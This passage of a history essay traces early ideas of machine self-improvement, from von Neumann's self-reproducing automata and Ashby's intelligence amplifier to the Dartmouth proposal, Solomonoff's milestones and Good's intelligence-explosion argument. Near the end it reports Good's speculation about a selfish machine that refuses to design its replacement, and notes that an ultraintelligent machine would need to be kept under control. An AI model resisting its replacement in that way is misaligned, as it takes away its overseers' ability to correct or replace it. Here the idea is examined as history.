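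Von Neumann avoided circularity by defining A, B and C to work for any X before he chose an X that refers to them. His scheme also avoids an infinite regress, in which the description would have to include a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, explains that the scheme avoids the regress by using the same chain in two ways. The constructor follows the chain as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copying to the duplication of genetic material, though he thought a real gene probably contains only general cues.

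The description can also cover an extra part, D, which may be any machine at all:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) produces (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

Suppose D is a calculator. A parent without a calculator then builds an offspring that has one, and because the offspring also carries the longer description, its own offspring will have calculators too. The parent has made a machine more complicated than itself, but someone, or some accident, had to add the calculator to the description. Von Neumann acknowledged in 1948 that a larger and more complex product requires a set of instructions that is presumably larger still, so the extra complexity comes from outside, with the instructions.

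Von Neumann's scheme allows mutation, which he defined as a random change to one element anywhere. If the change hits A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce fully. If it hits the part of the description that covers A, B or C, the offspring will be sterile. But if it hits the part that covers D, the offspring has a changed part, D′, and passes it on. Von Neumann used this inheritance of changes to distinguish his automaton from crystals, which also make more of themselves but which nobody wants to call self-reproducing. He suggested that true self-reproduction should include the ability to inherit mutations.

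### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that an automaton needs a certain minimum number of parts to make others as complex as itself or more so, and that with fewer parts it can make only simpler ones. He thought the minimum would be "in the millions" for automata built from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts. He had no good estimate, but expected someone to produce one "before terribly long".

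His construction shows that a sufficiently elaborate machine can escape the decline, but it does not prove the other half of his claim, that every smaller machine is subject to it. The claim also depends on a measure of complexity that von Neumann did not have. He used "complication" to mean the ability to do difficult and involved things, and he admitted that nobody knew how to measure this. Counting a machine's parts was a very crude substitute.

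He did work out much of a second version, in which the machine is a pattern on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. According to a 1955 estimate, the machine and its tape would take up about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time. The first working version, somewhat simplified, came in 1995. The 1955 estimate counts grid squares rather than physical parts such as girders and muscles, so it doesn't show whether "millions" was right.

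Von Neumann called the threshold a "critical size", ten months before Turing's comparison of minds with atomic piles appeared in print. He said that above this size, the process of automata building other automata could become "explosive" if properly arranged. He meant only that each automaton could produce others more complex and more capable than itself. Although the word suggests the later idea of an intelligence explosion, he did not say that the process would speed up. His description would fit a line of machines in which every generation gains one small ability, even if each gain took as long as the last.

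Von Neumann's scheme resembles the design version of self-improvement because machines produce their successors, and those successors can inherit variations. But no machine in the scheme works out a better design. The constructor follows its instructions without evaluating them, the copier duplicates errors along with everything else, and the controller can only start the other two units and tie and cut things. Changes come from whoever writes the description or from chance, and nothing inside the automaton compares the result with what went before. Turing's experimenter, by contrast, could think of a change that would cure a weakness in the child machine.

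Commentators disagree about why von Neumann studied self-reproducing automata. Taylor and Dorin think he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* presents his goal as a logical theory of life that would state what matter needs in order to evolve. The manuscript he worked on in 1952 and 1953 is consistent with both readings. One of its five main questions is whether automata can progress from simpler to more complicated types and from less to more efficient ones. Von Neumann promised firm answers to the questions about construction and reproduction, but said that an answer about evolution would mean little until someone had defined "efficiency". He died in 1957 without finishing the manuscript.

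In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a visiting researcher in von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, began to test whether unguided variation improves anything. He spent his nights running evolution experiments on the institute's new computer. His "organisms" were whole numbers on a strip of squares. In the simplest version, which he had first worked through by hand, a number n copied itself into the square n places away, and when two numbers tried to enter the same square, a different number appeared there. This gave him reproduction and mutation, but the numbers never became "anything more complex than plain numbers". When he changed the rules so that a number needed a nearby helper to reproduce, groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, repaired damage and suffered from parasites.

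In further experiments in 1959 and 1960, when groups of numbers competed for a square, Barricelli had them play a small board game called Tac Tix, using part of each group's numbers as its strategy. In several runs, the share of groups that played with any skill rose. Results varied, and in at least one run a parasite interfered with further progress. Blind variation can therefore produce better players without reasoning about the game, but not dependably. Barricelli also had to supply the game, the rule for reading numbers as a strategy, and numbers that could already reproduce.

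### McCulloch's builder that learns

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch attended von Neumann's 1948 lecture. He and the logician Walter Pitts had shown that a network of idealized nerve cells can carry out any behavior that can be described completely and unambiguously. In the discussion afterward, McCulloch asked about computers that could replace their own parts after an air raid. Von Neumann thought this was possible in principle but hindered by poor materials, since damaged metal, unlike damaged tissue, does not tend to restore itself.

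Four years later McCulloch restated von Neumann's proposal. A general-purpose computer, joined to an assembling machine and a tape duplicator, could pick up parts from its surroundings, build a machine like itself, insert the program and release it. He added that because such a machine can learn, "it could make other machines better adapted to its environment", or machines that change as the environment changes.

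This combines the two versions of self-improvement. The parent improves through experience, as in the learning version, and what it has learned makes its successors better, as in the design version. The economist Alfred Marshall had partly anticipated this combination in about 1867, when he described to a discussion club in Cambridge an imaginary machine that learned by tightening the bands between wheels that had turned together. He added that it "might make others like itself", which would vary by accident and undergo natural selection. His paper was not printed until 1994. In Marshall's version, better machines arise by chance and are kept by selection, whereas McCulloch's builder can use what it has learned.

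For that to happen, the builder would need an ability that von Neumann's automaton lacks. A von Neumann machine builds its offspring from the description it received, so a parent that has learned to avoid a hazard would still produce offspring that have not. To pass on what it learned, the parent would have to write it into the description, which would take an engineer's knowledge of which design changes produce which changes in behavior. A better-adapted machine is also not necessarily better at building machines, so the gains need not build on one another.

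McCulloch was thinking about machines in society at the time. *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (McCulloch, 1952), which he read in New York that September, argued that the physical sciences had no way to state problems about adaptive, thoughtful or communicative behavior, but that newer sciences such as information theory did.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Ashby's 1952 article "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" addressed the common objection that a machine can do no more than its designer put into it. He connected the question with an old argument for the existence of God, which takes it as self-evident that nothing can show more design than its maker gave it. Ashby replied that a machine can outplay its designer if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. Its skill then comes from both the designer and the environment. This is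 self-improvement by learning, and Samuel's checkers program later confirmed Ashby's claim.

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, extended the argument from chess to problems that no human being can solve. He thought society had become too complicated for the people who ran it, and that waiting for a genius would not help, because few people scored above 150 on IQ tests and none above 200. Waiting for one would be like the Romans trying to get more power by breeding stronger slaves. A modern workman can use a thousand horsepower, although his muscles supply only about a tenth of one. Ashby wrote that with an amplifier of the same ratio, about 10,000 to one, a person could bring "an I.Q of a million" to a problem. The arithmetic works for someone with an IQ of 100, but an IQ of a million is meaningless because IQ compares people with one another.

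Ashby's argument rests on the claim that intelligence is selection. Ideas are easy to produce, because any random process will produce every answer if it runs for long enough. Ashby took an equation of 13 symbols, each chosen from a set of 50. There are 50¹³ such strings, or roughly 2⁷³, so it takes 73 binary digits to pick out one. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimeter of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, if we read a left turn as one digit and a right turn as the other. A child who doodles the same equation is not a mathematician, since the child will doodle false ones just as readily. With training, the child writes fewer equations and a larger share of them are right.

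If intelligence is selection, amplifying it means getting more selection out than one puts in. Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory. That is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000, so Ashby's one-bit choice has led to a selection more than fifteen times as large.

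The example proves less than it seems to, since the secretary can find the number only because somebody compiled the directory. Most of the selecting had therefore been done before Ashby made his choice. His proposed machine has no directory and has to find its answer by trial. Ashby explained how by analogy with a man stoking a furnace. The stoker cannot get more energy out of the coal than it contains, but with a little effort he releases much more energy than his muscles could supply. In the machine, a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube, takes the place of the coal. The designer couples the machine to the system that needs fixing and arranges for the machine to come to rest only when a chosen condition holds. Until then, the machine keeps disturbing the system at random.

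Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four interacting boxes of electrical components, each with a needle. If a bystander upset the settings, the homeostat tried new ones until all four needles were stable at the center. Its settings came from about 300,000 combinations based on a table of random numbers, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which would succeed.

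The more selective a random search has to be, the longer it takes. Picking one option out of 50,000 by blind trial takes 50,000 attempts on average, and the number of options grows exponentially with the number of things to decide. Ashby used chess as an example, estimating that two moves by each side allow about 6⁴⁰ possibilities, which a machine checking a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years to go through. He got this figure by letting all ten of a player's men move at once. In real chess a player moves only one man at a time, which leaves about 60 options per turn and 13 million sequences. The same machine could check those in 13 seconds.

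The general difficulty is real, however, and Ashby spent half the article on it. His best answer was to search for the parts of a solution separately. A problem with a thousand components and a hundred options for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any machine to try. But if the components are independent, the machine has to try only 100,000 options, which takes little more than a day at one a second. Ashby thought that social and economic systems often divide into independent parts, at least for a time, but conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately. He also noted that gradual change in nature makes a search easier, as it does for evolution, which he considered formally very close to his own method.

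### Who supplies the criterion?

Ashby's amplifier needs a test to determine when to stop, however fast it searches. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, defines the device partly by its use of "an externally specified criterion" to make selections. On this account, the intelligence that the device amplifies comes from the choice of the criterion and the construction of the machine.

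Ashby accepted this. In his main example, the people in charge ask for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. "This is our selection", he wrote. The machine then has to find an organization of society that meets these conditions and remains stable. He claimed only that the machine's selection can be much larger than the one people make when they state what they want.

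That answers the objection that a machine cannot outdo its designer, but it leaves the designer with a harder job than Ashby suggested. The machine stops at the first stable arrangement that passes the test, whatever its other effects. If the test were a low rate of violent crime, a society that locked up every young man might pass. The designer has to add a condition to rule this out, and another for each unwelcome arrangement that someone can foresee. Much of the intelligence needed to solve a social problem goes into stating it, and the amplifier does not help with that.

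Ashby also distinguished what he called "our problem", which is to design and build the solving machine, from the machine's problem, which is the one we want it to solve. He never proposed giving the machine our problem, so his amplifier gets no better at searching, however many problems it solves. Had he asked it to search for a better solving machine, and then used that machine to search for the next, he would have arrived at the design version of self-improvement and come close to the argument that Good later made famous.

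Von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby did not predict when machines would build or select better machines. The closest von Neumann came was to say that the minimum number of parts would be estimated fairly soon, while McCulloch wrote about what a learning builder could do. Of the works described here, only Campbell's story gives a year for machines that design machines, 2538. Ashby was the most confident that work could begin, and said that the building of such machines "can start today". But he also saw a long way to go before an amplifier would be in operation, and after calculating search times he concluded only that the possibility of success was "still open".

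## Self-improvement in the Dartmouth proposal of 1955

In June 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, a founder of information theory, met an official of the Rockefeller Foundation to find out what research on thinking machines the foundation might fund. They suggested inviting Ashby, among others. They wrote the formal request with Minsky, then at Harvard, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. McCarthy chose a new name for the subject, "artificial intelligence".

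In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for $13,500 to bring ten people together for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They aimed to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and "improve themselves".

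### Three sentences and no scheme

The proposal lists seven aspects of the problem. The fifth is self-improvement, which gets three sentences. The proposal predicts that a truly intelligent machine will "probably" carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement". It adds that people have proposed "some schemes for doing this", which deserve further study, and that it is probably possible to study the question abstractly as well.

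The proposers predicted what a truly intelligent machine would do if somebody built one, but they did not say when that would be. They expected the machine to improve itself because it was already intelligent, whereas Turing's child machine was to become intelligent through its education. They did not suggest that each improvement would make the next one easier.

The Dartmouth proposal's only forecast with a date is that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on "one or more" of the problems by working together for a summer. Progress on language alone would have fulfilled it, even if nobody had worked on self-improvement.

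The proposal's item on self-improvement is three sentences long, but another item on the list implies that the subject is more important than those sentences suggest. McCarthy and colleagues thought that the main obstacle to simulating the brain was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", not the speed or memory of computers. If they were right, a machine that could write better programs would have removed the main obstacle, though they did not draw this conclusion.

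### What the schemes may have been

Elsewhere in the list, the proposers credited McCulloch, Pitts, Minsky, Rochester and others with work on networks of neurons, and Shannon and McCarthy with partial results on the efficiency of calculations. They credited nobody with a scheme for self-improvement, so we can only infer what those schemes were from what the proposers knew.

Learning machines are the most likely candidates. According to the proposal's biographical notes, Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells, and Shannon had results on "the design of machines that learn". None of the seven items is specifically about learning from experience, so the proposers may have counted such learning as self-improvement. But they used the word "learning" in their opening conjecture, and could have used it again if they had meant only that.

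Other candidates are closer to the design version. Rochester had worked out techniques of "automatic programming", which then meant having a computer do part of the work of preparing programs, such as translating them into machine instructions. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon had hoped that solving chess would open the way to machines that design relay and switching circuits, from which engineers built computers. His *Computers and Automata*, a survey he submitted in 1953, also discussed von Neumann's self-reproducing machines. The theory of these machines would be a natural starting point for an abstract study of self-improvement, though the proposal does not mention it.

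The original typescript had 17 pages plus a title page. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the proposal by McCarthy and colleagues in 2006, it left out the four proposers' individual plans for the summer. None of the four chose self-improvement as his topic, but each planned work that bears on it.

Minsky wanted a machine that learns by trial and error but first tests its actions on an internal model of its surroundings. It would build the model by learning how each of its movements changes what it senses. Its experiments in the outside world would then seem "rather clever", because it would already have rejected the worst ideas. He hoped to have a design nearly ready for programming by the summer.

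Rochester asked how a machine could show originality. He expected a computer to behave chaotically and soon halt if it executed a random number as an instruction once every 10,000 steps. But he thought well-guided randomness would probably be necessary to overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". He believed research on the problem would eventually succeed, but he did not know "how many years or generations it would take".

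Shannon proposed to develop a series of simplified environments, each with a model brain that could adapt to it, and to progress from easy cases to advanced ones. As in Turing's cycle of 1950, each machine would adapt, and a person would design the next machine.

McCarthy planned an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself. He noted that English speakers can comment on their own progress with a problem, but that no formal language yet allowed this. A machine with this ability could notice that a method was failing and try to change it. That would be a step toward machines that design machines, but the only uses McCarthy mentioned were learning to play games well and doing "other tasks".

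### What the group did in the summer of 1956

Ray Solomonoff, a physics graduate working for a research company in New York, was one of only three people who stayed for the whole summer, along with McCarthy and Minsky. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the events largely from her husband's handwritten notes. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, from June 18 to August 17. Ray listed twenty people who came, but a daily session usually had between three and eight. McCarthy later explained that the foundation had given only about half the money he requested and that people had other commitments. So the group never worked together for a summer in the way the forecast required.

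Self-improvement was not the main subject at Dartmouth. In May, McCarthy had told the foundation that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalizations. In August he asked the others whether they would like to work on chess together. Minsky was "very much against" it, and the group never took on a joint project. Grace Solomonoff describes no session devoted to self-improvement, though some discussions came close to the subject.

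On July 23 Ashby explained his homeostat, and Solomonoff noted that it had no memory of its earlier solutions. If it learned to handle situation A and then situation B, relearning A took as long as learning it the first time. The homeostat could therefore adapt repeatedly without getting better at adapting. Two weeks later Samuel talked about his checkers program. That program and Richard Friedberg's later machine for evolving programs were among the period's practical tests of machine learning.

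Minsky came closer to the idea of machines that design machines on August 13, when he proposed a machine that would prove geometry theorems by drawing diagrams. Solomonoff thought Minsky's main idea was to study heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems, and eventually to generalize about them to get "methods of inventing new ones". A machine that invented its own heuristics would be improving how it solves problems, but it's unclear from Solomonoff's note whether the machine or its designers would do the inventing.

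Solomonoff also raised a difficulty with McCarthy's approach. A machine that worked within only one system of logic would learn only about that system, and any rules it found for improving programs would probably be useless for, say, trigonometry. This matters for any claim that improvements build on one another, because a machine that gets better at improving one kind of program may be no better at improving others.

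Solomonoff was not impressed by the summer as a whole. He wrote that it "wasn't very suggestive" and had given him an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is". But he thought the others might eventually invent a thinking machine simply by working on more and more interesting special problems.

### A machine that learns from worked examples

Ray Solomonoff's *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956) contains the fullest surviving scheme from that summer, a machine that studies correctly worked arithmetic problems and then fills in the missing digits in new ones. Each problem is a pattern of symbols on a seven-by-ten grid. In the first lessons, the top row has an equals sign followed by 0s and 1s, and the row below repeats the digits.

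The machine starts with single symbols and combines them into small patterns, such as a 1 directly above another 1. It discards any pattern that an earlier example contradicts. In the first exercise, three patterns survive and all give the right answer, but only one expresses the rule of copying, and the other two fit by accident. On the second problem, two patterns with equally good records disagree, so the machine makes no prediction. The answer to that problem contradicts both accidental patterns, so only the copying pattern is left for the third.

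Solomonoff then introduces a sign, ~, which means that the lower row has the opposite digits. No pattern of two digits now fits all the examples, so the machine tries patterns of three symbols that include the sign. Later, when a blank is one square farther from the sign, the machine puts the parts that worked before slightly farther apart and again gets the right answer.

It can do this because it keeps a score for the parts of a pattern as well as for the pattern itself. In simplified notation, the score of a pattern is

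U = (C + Wp) / (τ + W)

The score predicted from the record of the pattern's parts is p, and W is the weight of that prediction. τ is the number of blanks the machine has encountered so far, and C is the number of those to which the pattern has applied. A contradicted pattern gets C = 0. At the start, when τ is 0, the score is p, and with more experience it approaches C/τ. For example, if p is 0.2 and W is 10, a pattern that has applied to 30 of 90 blanks scores 0.32, close to the observed rate of one third.

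The machine therefore learned from the examples which patterns to rely on and which parts to try first when it needed new patterns. Unlike Samuel's checkers program, Solomonoff's machine generated its own patterns, though only on paper and for very easy problems. Solomonoff worked through twenty of these problems by hand and admitted that the search was exhaustive and not very efficient. A single wrong example could destroy much of the machine's ability to predict.

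This is the learning version of self-improvement, since Solomonoff supplied the operations that turn old patterns into new ones and experience could not change them. But he also planned a more complex machine that could change these operations through experience. The rules for making new patterns would often have the same form as the patterns, so the machine could combine and test rules as it did patterns. It would also give its answers as probabilities, which would help it judge a new method of prediction that was usually but not always right. In a preface he added in December 1956, Solomonoff wrote that it was possible to program such a machine "to work on the problem of improving itself".

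The planned machine would have done some of its designer's work, and it anticipated what Good called type II learning three years later. But Solomonoff gave no example of a rule that it would change, and no date. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff (2026) says the whole paper is about how machines could improve themselves by induction. That is true of the learning version, but only a few sentences deal with a machine that improves its own methods. She also quotes Minsky's recollection that Ray Solomonoff's ideas "completely replaced" his own earlier neural-network approach to learning.

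### Self-improvement as a milestone, 1985

Almost thirty years later, Ray Solomonoff still regarded a machine that could improve itself as a future goal. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out seven milestones, starting with the Dartmouth summer.

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
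| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | The same as C |
| E | A machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in certain fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
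| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

The more likely range for B is 1987 to 2010. If C followed five to ten years later, it would come between 1992 and 2020, or as late as 2045 if the wider range for B is right.

Solomonoff's milestone C meant the design version of self-improvement, in which the machine redesigns its own methods. He gave two examples of failure to achieve this. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had both attended the Dartmouth summer, could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good heuristics for itself. Solomonoff discussed learning separately, as part of the general theory, so learning from examples would not have been enough for C.

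Solomonoff expected the fastest progress after F, when machines would do as much computer science as people did. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every four years, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. If c is the size of this community compared with the human one, x is the computing power per dollar compared with its starting value, and R is the rate of spending on new machines, then

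dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

where A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. More computer scientists make computing cheaper faster, and cheaper computing buys more artificial computer scientists. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because the growth rate rises with the square of c, the community becomes infinitely large after a finite time. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985, but only 100 million in 2025. If spending then continued at ten million dollars a year, the "infinity point" would come around 2036.

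These equations also describe the design version, but the improvement happens differently than in milestone C. The artificial scientists improve the hardware for later machines, and no individual machine has to become more intelligent or rewrite its own methods. In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that one large machine should achieve much more than the same computing power divided among separate scientists, because its parts could communicate in full detail.

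He thought the infinity marked a point where the equations would break down, but he still considered growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely within the 11 years. By his equations, the community takes more than five years to double, reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point, and reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before it. His forecast of hundredfold growth therefore relies on the equations during the period when he thought they were most likely to fail.

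## Good's machine that designs better machines, 1951 to 1965

Solomonoff's 1985 equations expressed mathematically an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good had stated in three sentences twenty years earlier. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He cited three of his own earlier texts for this idea, which changed a good deal between them: a book review from 1951, a lecture that IBM printed in 1959 and an essay from 1962.

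### A machine that does its own programming

The book under review was *Calculating Instruments and Machines* by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who kept an open mind about whether machines would ever "think for themselves". In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) took this phrase to mean handling symbols in a useful but unpredictable way. He pointed out that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, because it was "a question of producing a suitable programme".

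Good then suggested that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". He also suggested that a machine that was nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, could become "a modern oracle".

On a stored-program computer, a new program is almost a new machine, so the review already points to the idea of machines that design machines. But Good treated the ability to program as the sign that a machine had caught up with us, and he wrote nothing about what it would do next. The review doesn't mention a successor machine or an intelligence explosion, and it gives no dates, although Good later cited it as a source for the explosion idea.

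### Type II learning

Good's lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State in December 1958 was mainly about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognize shapes. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) also gave a general definition of learning. An organization that has an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it learns if it changes the procedure in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve the procedure.

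The method for changing the procedure is itself a procedure, which Good called type II. In type II learning, experience changes this method too, again with some tendency to improve it. He added "and so on", so there could be learning of type III or higher. He conjectured that successive layers of the brain's cortex correspond to higher and higher types.

In Samuel's checkers program, the weighted formula for scoring positions was the procedure, and the rule for correcting the weights was the type II procedure. Samuel revised that rule himself, so he did the type II learning. In the robotics equations given earlier, ordinary learning changes x and type II learning changes φ.

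Good saw that a machine can learn without a teacher only if it can tell when it has improved. An automaton that could detect a better way of classifying its experiences could "reward" itself. Statisticians already had a formula for how well a classification separates data points that fall into clusters. Good thought other kinds of experience would require a measure of how simple a hypothesis is. People who lack such a measure rely on their aesthetic pleasure in simple ideas, and he concluded that an automaton would also need a tendency to favor simple hypotheses.

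Good described the explosion eight pages after type II learning in the printed lecture, but he did not connect the two. He tied the explosion only to machines that design better machines. A machine that kept improving the way it learns might also improve faster and faster, without designing any other machine.

### A $100 million machine and a critical size

Good told his audience at IBM that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people could put it to work "designing an even better machine". An "explosion" would then clearly occur, he said. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. This might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

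Between 1951 and 1965, Good added the idea that one machine would design a second. He did not argue that the second would design a third, or that each new machine would take less time to appear than the last. He only implied both ideas by using the word "explosion."

He also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near "the critical size", a phrase that recalls Turing's comparison of minds with atomic piles. Good did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant the point at which a machine can design a better one. The world would then go from having no very good machines to having large numbers of excellent ones in "only a very short transition period". He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

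The short transition depends on the claim that lesser machines are of little use, which Good did not argue for. If machines become useful long before they can design their successors, people will have plenty of warning, though an explosion could still follow. By 1962 Good was willing to consider machines that are "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating languages and writing uninspired music, and that never advance beyond those tasks.

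### From a lizard to Newton

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route to the machine that would start the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about the last million. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one at the level of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Once people had educated this last machine and taught it how it was built, they would ask it to design a larger and "far more economical" one.

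How long evolution took over each stage is a poor guide to how hard that stage would be for an engineer, and Good did not show that the step from an ordinary baby to Newton is small. He mentioned one reason for doubt in a note, that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be too hard to organize and become "mentally unbalanced". But he preferred other explanations of why people are not more intelligent, such as the difficulty of walking upright with a larger head.

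In 1962 Good expected "an explosive development in science", which he defined as one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Medicine, for example, would make giant strides every month. An explosion in science differs from an explosion in intelligence, because a thousand copies of one machine with Newton's ability might transform physics even if none of them became more intelligent or designed anything better than itself.

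Good also considered that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He returned to the problem in 1965, citing a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

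This works for a machine that only wants to keep its job. A machine that wants to remain as it is might object to being changed beyond recognition as much as to being replaced. The difference between a changed copy and a separate successor therefore matters little to an engineer, but it could matter a great deal to a machine with such preferences.

Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling to machine intelligence, but he admitted that there might be one. In that case, he saw the main hope of explosive progress in specially bred men and women, who might eventually find a way through the ceiling for the machines as well. An editor of the book added that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

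### The argument of 1965

Most of the 1965 paper deals with the brain, memory and the meaning of words. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one short paragraph:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
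4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention" people would ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first two steps show only that the machine is a better designer than people are, not that it can design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, and it designs better than they do, then it can design a machine better than the best that people can design, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

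This reasoning assumes that there is room for improvement. Even the cleverest designer cannot write a tic-tac-toe program that beats a perfect one. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence. That is a good reason to expect machines somewhat more intelligent than we are, but we cannot infer much from it about how far the improvement would go.

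The argument also holds only if machines that could design better machines would do so. Chalmers adds the condition that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of motivation, stops the machines from using their abilities. He considers lack of motivation the most likely obstacle, since people may decide not to build such machines, or the machines may realize that creating successors is not in their interests. Good's selfish machine is an early form of this objection.

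Chalmers shows that Good's argument does not need the general notion of intelligence that Good assumed. It needs only some ability, such as programming, for which a more capable system can always create a proportionately more capable one. An explosion might therefore begin with a machine that is far from ultraintelligent. This version of the argument is close to Good's 1951 remark about a machine that does its own programming. But other abilities, such as making peace, would improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, and could improve little even as machines became much better at programming.

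Good thought that clever people overlooked the intelligence explosion. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good answered that if such a machine were possible, one at double the cost would fairly probably be ultraintelligent. This repeats his claim that the transition from human-level to ultraintelligent machines would be short, but measures it in money instead of time. One of his own asides counts against this argument. He noted that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, and added that some whales are perhaps ultraintelligent.

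Good was sure that the machine would be worth the money, "although the sign is uncertain". The economist C. F. Carter had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested a value a million times as great for an ultraintelligent machine, or one "megakeynes".

### An education before the explosion

Good still expected machines to improve by learning when he turned to machines that design machines. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to include a vast artificial neural network that could use an ordinary computer. Many of its parts would work at the same time, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters and receivers.

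The network would learn by changing the strength of its artificial synapses, the connections between its neurons. Good proposed a fixed set of possible strengths for each synapse. A synapse that had helped activate or inhibit a neuron would have a small chance of moving up one step, and a synapse that had been idle for some time would have a small chance of moving down one. If the chances were large, the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

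People would teach the machine partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and its instruction would "resemble that of a child". In this respect it is a successor to Turing's child machine. Like Turing, Good wanted it to learn ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly, and he added that it could later teach the instructor. He thought its education would be easier if it were "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's actions are concrete.

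People would design this first machine by successive approximation, using "speculation, theory, and experiment", much as the experimenter does in Turing's cycle of redesign. Good wrote that "later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

So the first designer gets its ability by learning, and machines then design all the later ones. Good did not consider whether the later machines would also need education. If each needed a year of it, each generation would take at least a year, however quickly the previous machine finished the design. A machine might copy what it had learned into its successor, but this would be hard if the successor stored knowledge differently.

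### What "unquestionably" assumes

Even if every machine designs a better one, an intelligence explosion does not have to follow. Whether one does depends on how much better each machine is and how long it takes to arrive. Suppose the first new machine takes two years and improves ability by 10 percent. After that, the gains may stay the same or halve each time, and the intervals may also stay the same or halve.

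| Gain in ability | Every generation takes two years | Each generation takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent every time | 10.8 times the original ability after 25 generations, or 50 years | No limit, within four years |
| 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on | Never more than about 1.21 times | About 1.21 times, within four years |

The figures come from three short calculations:

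1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4

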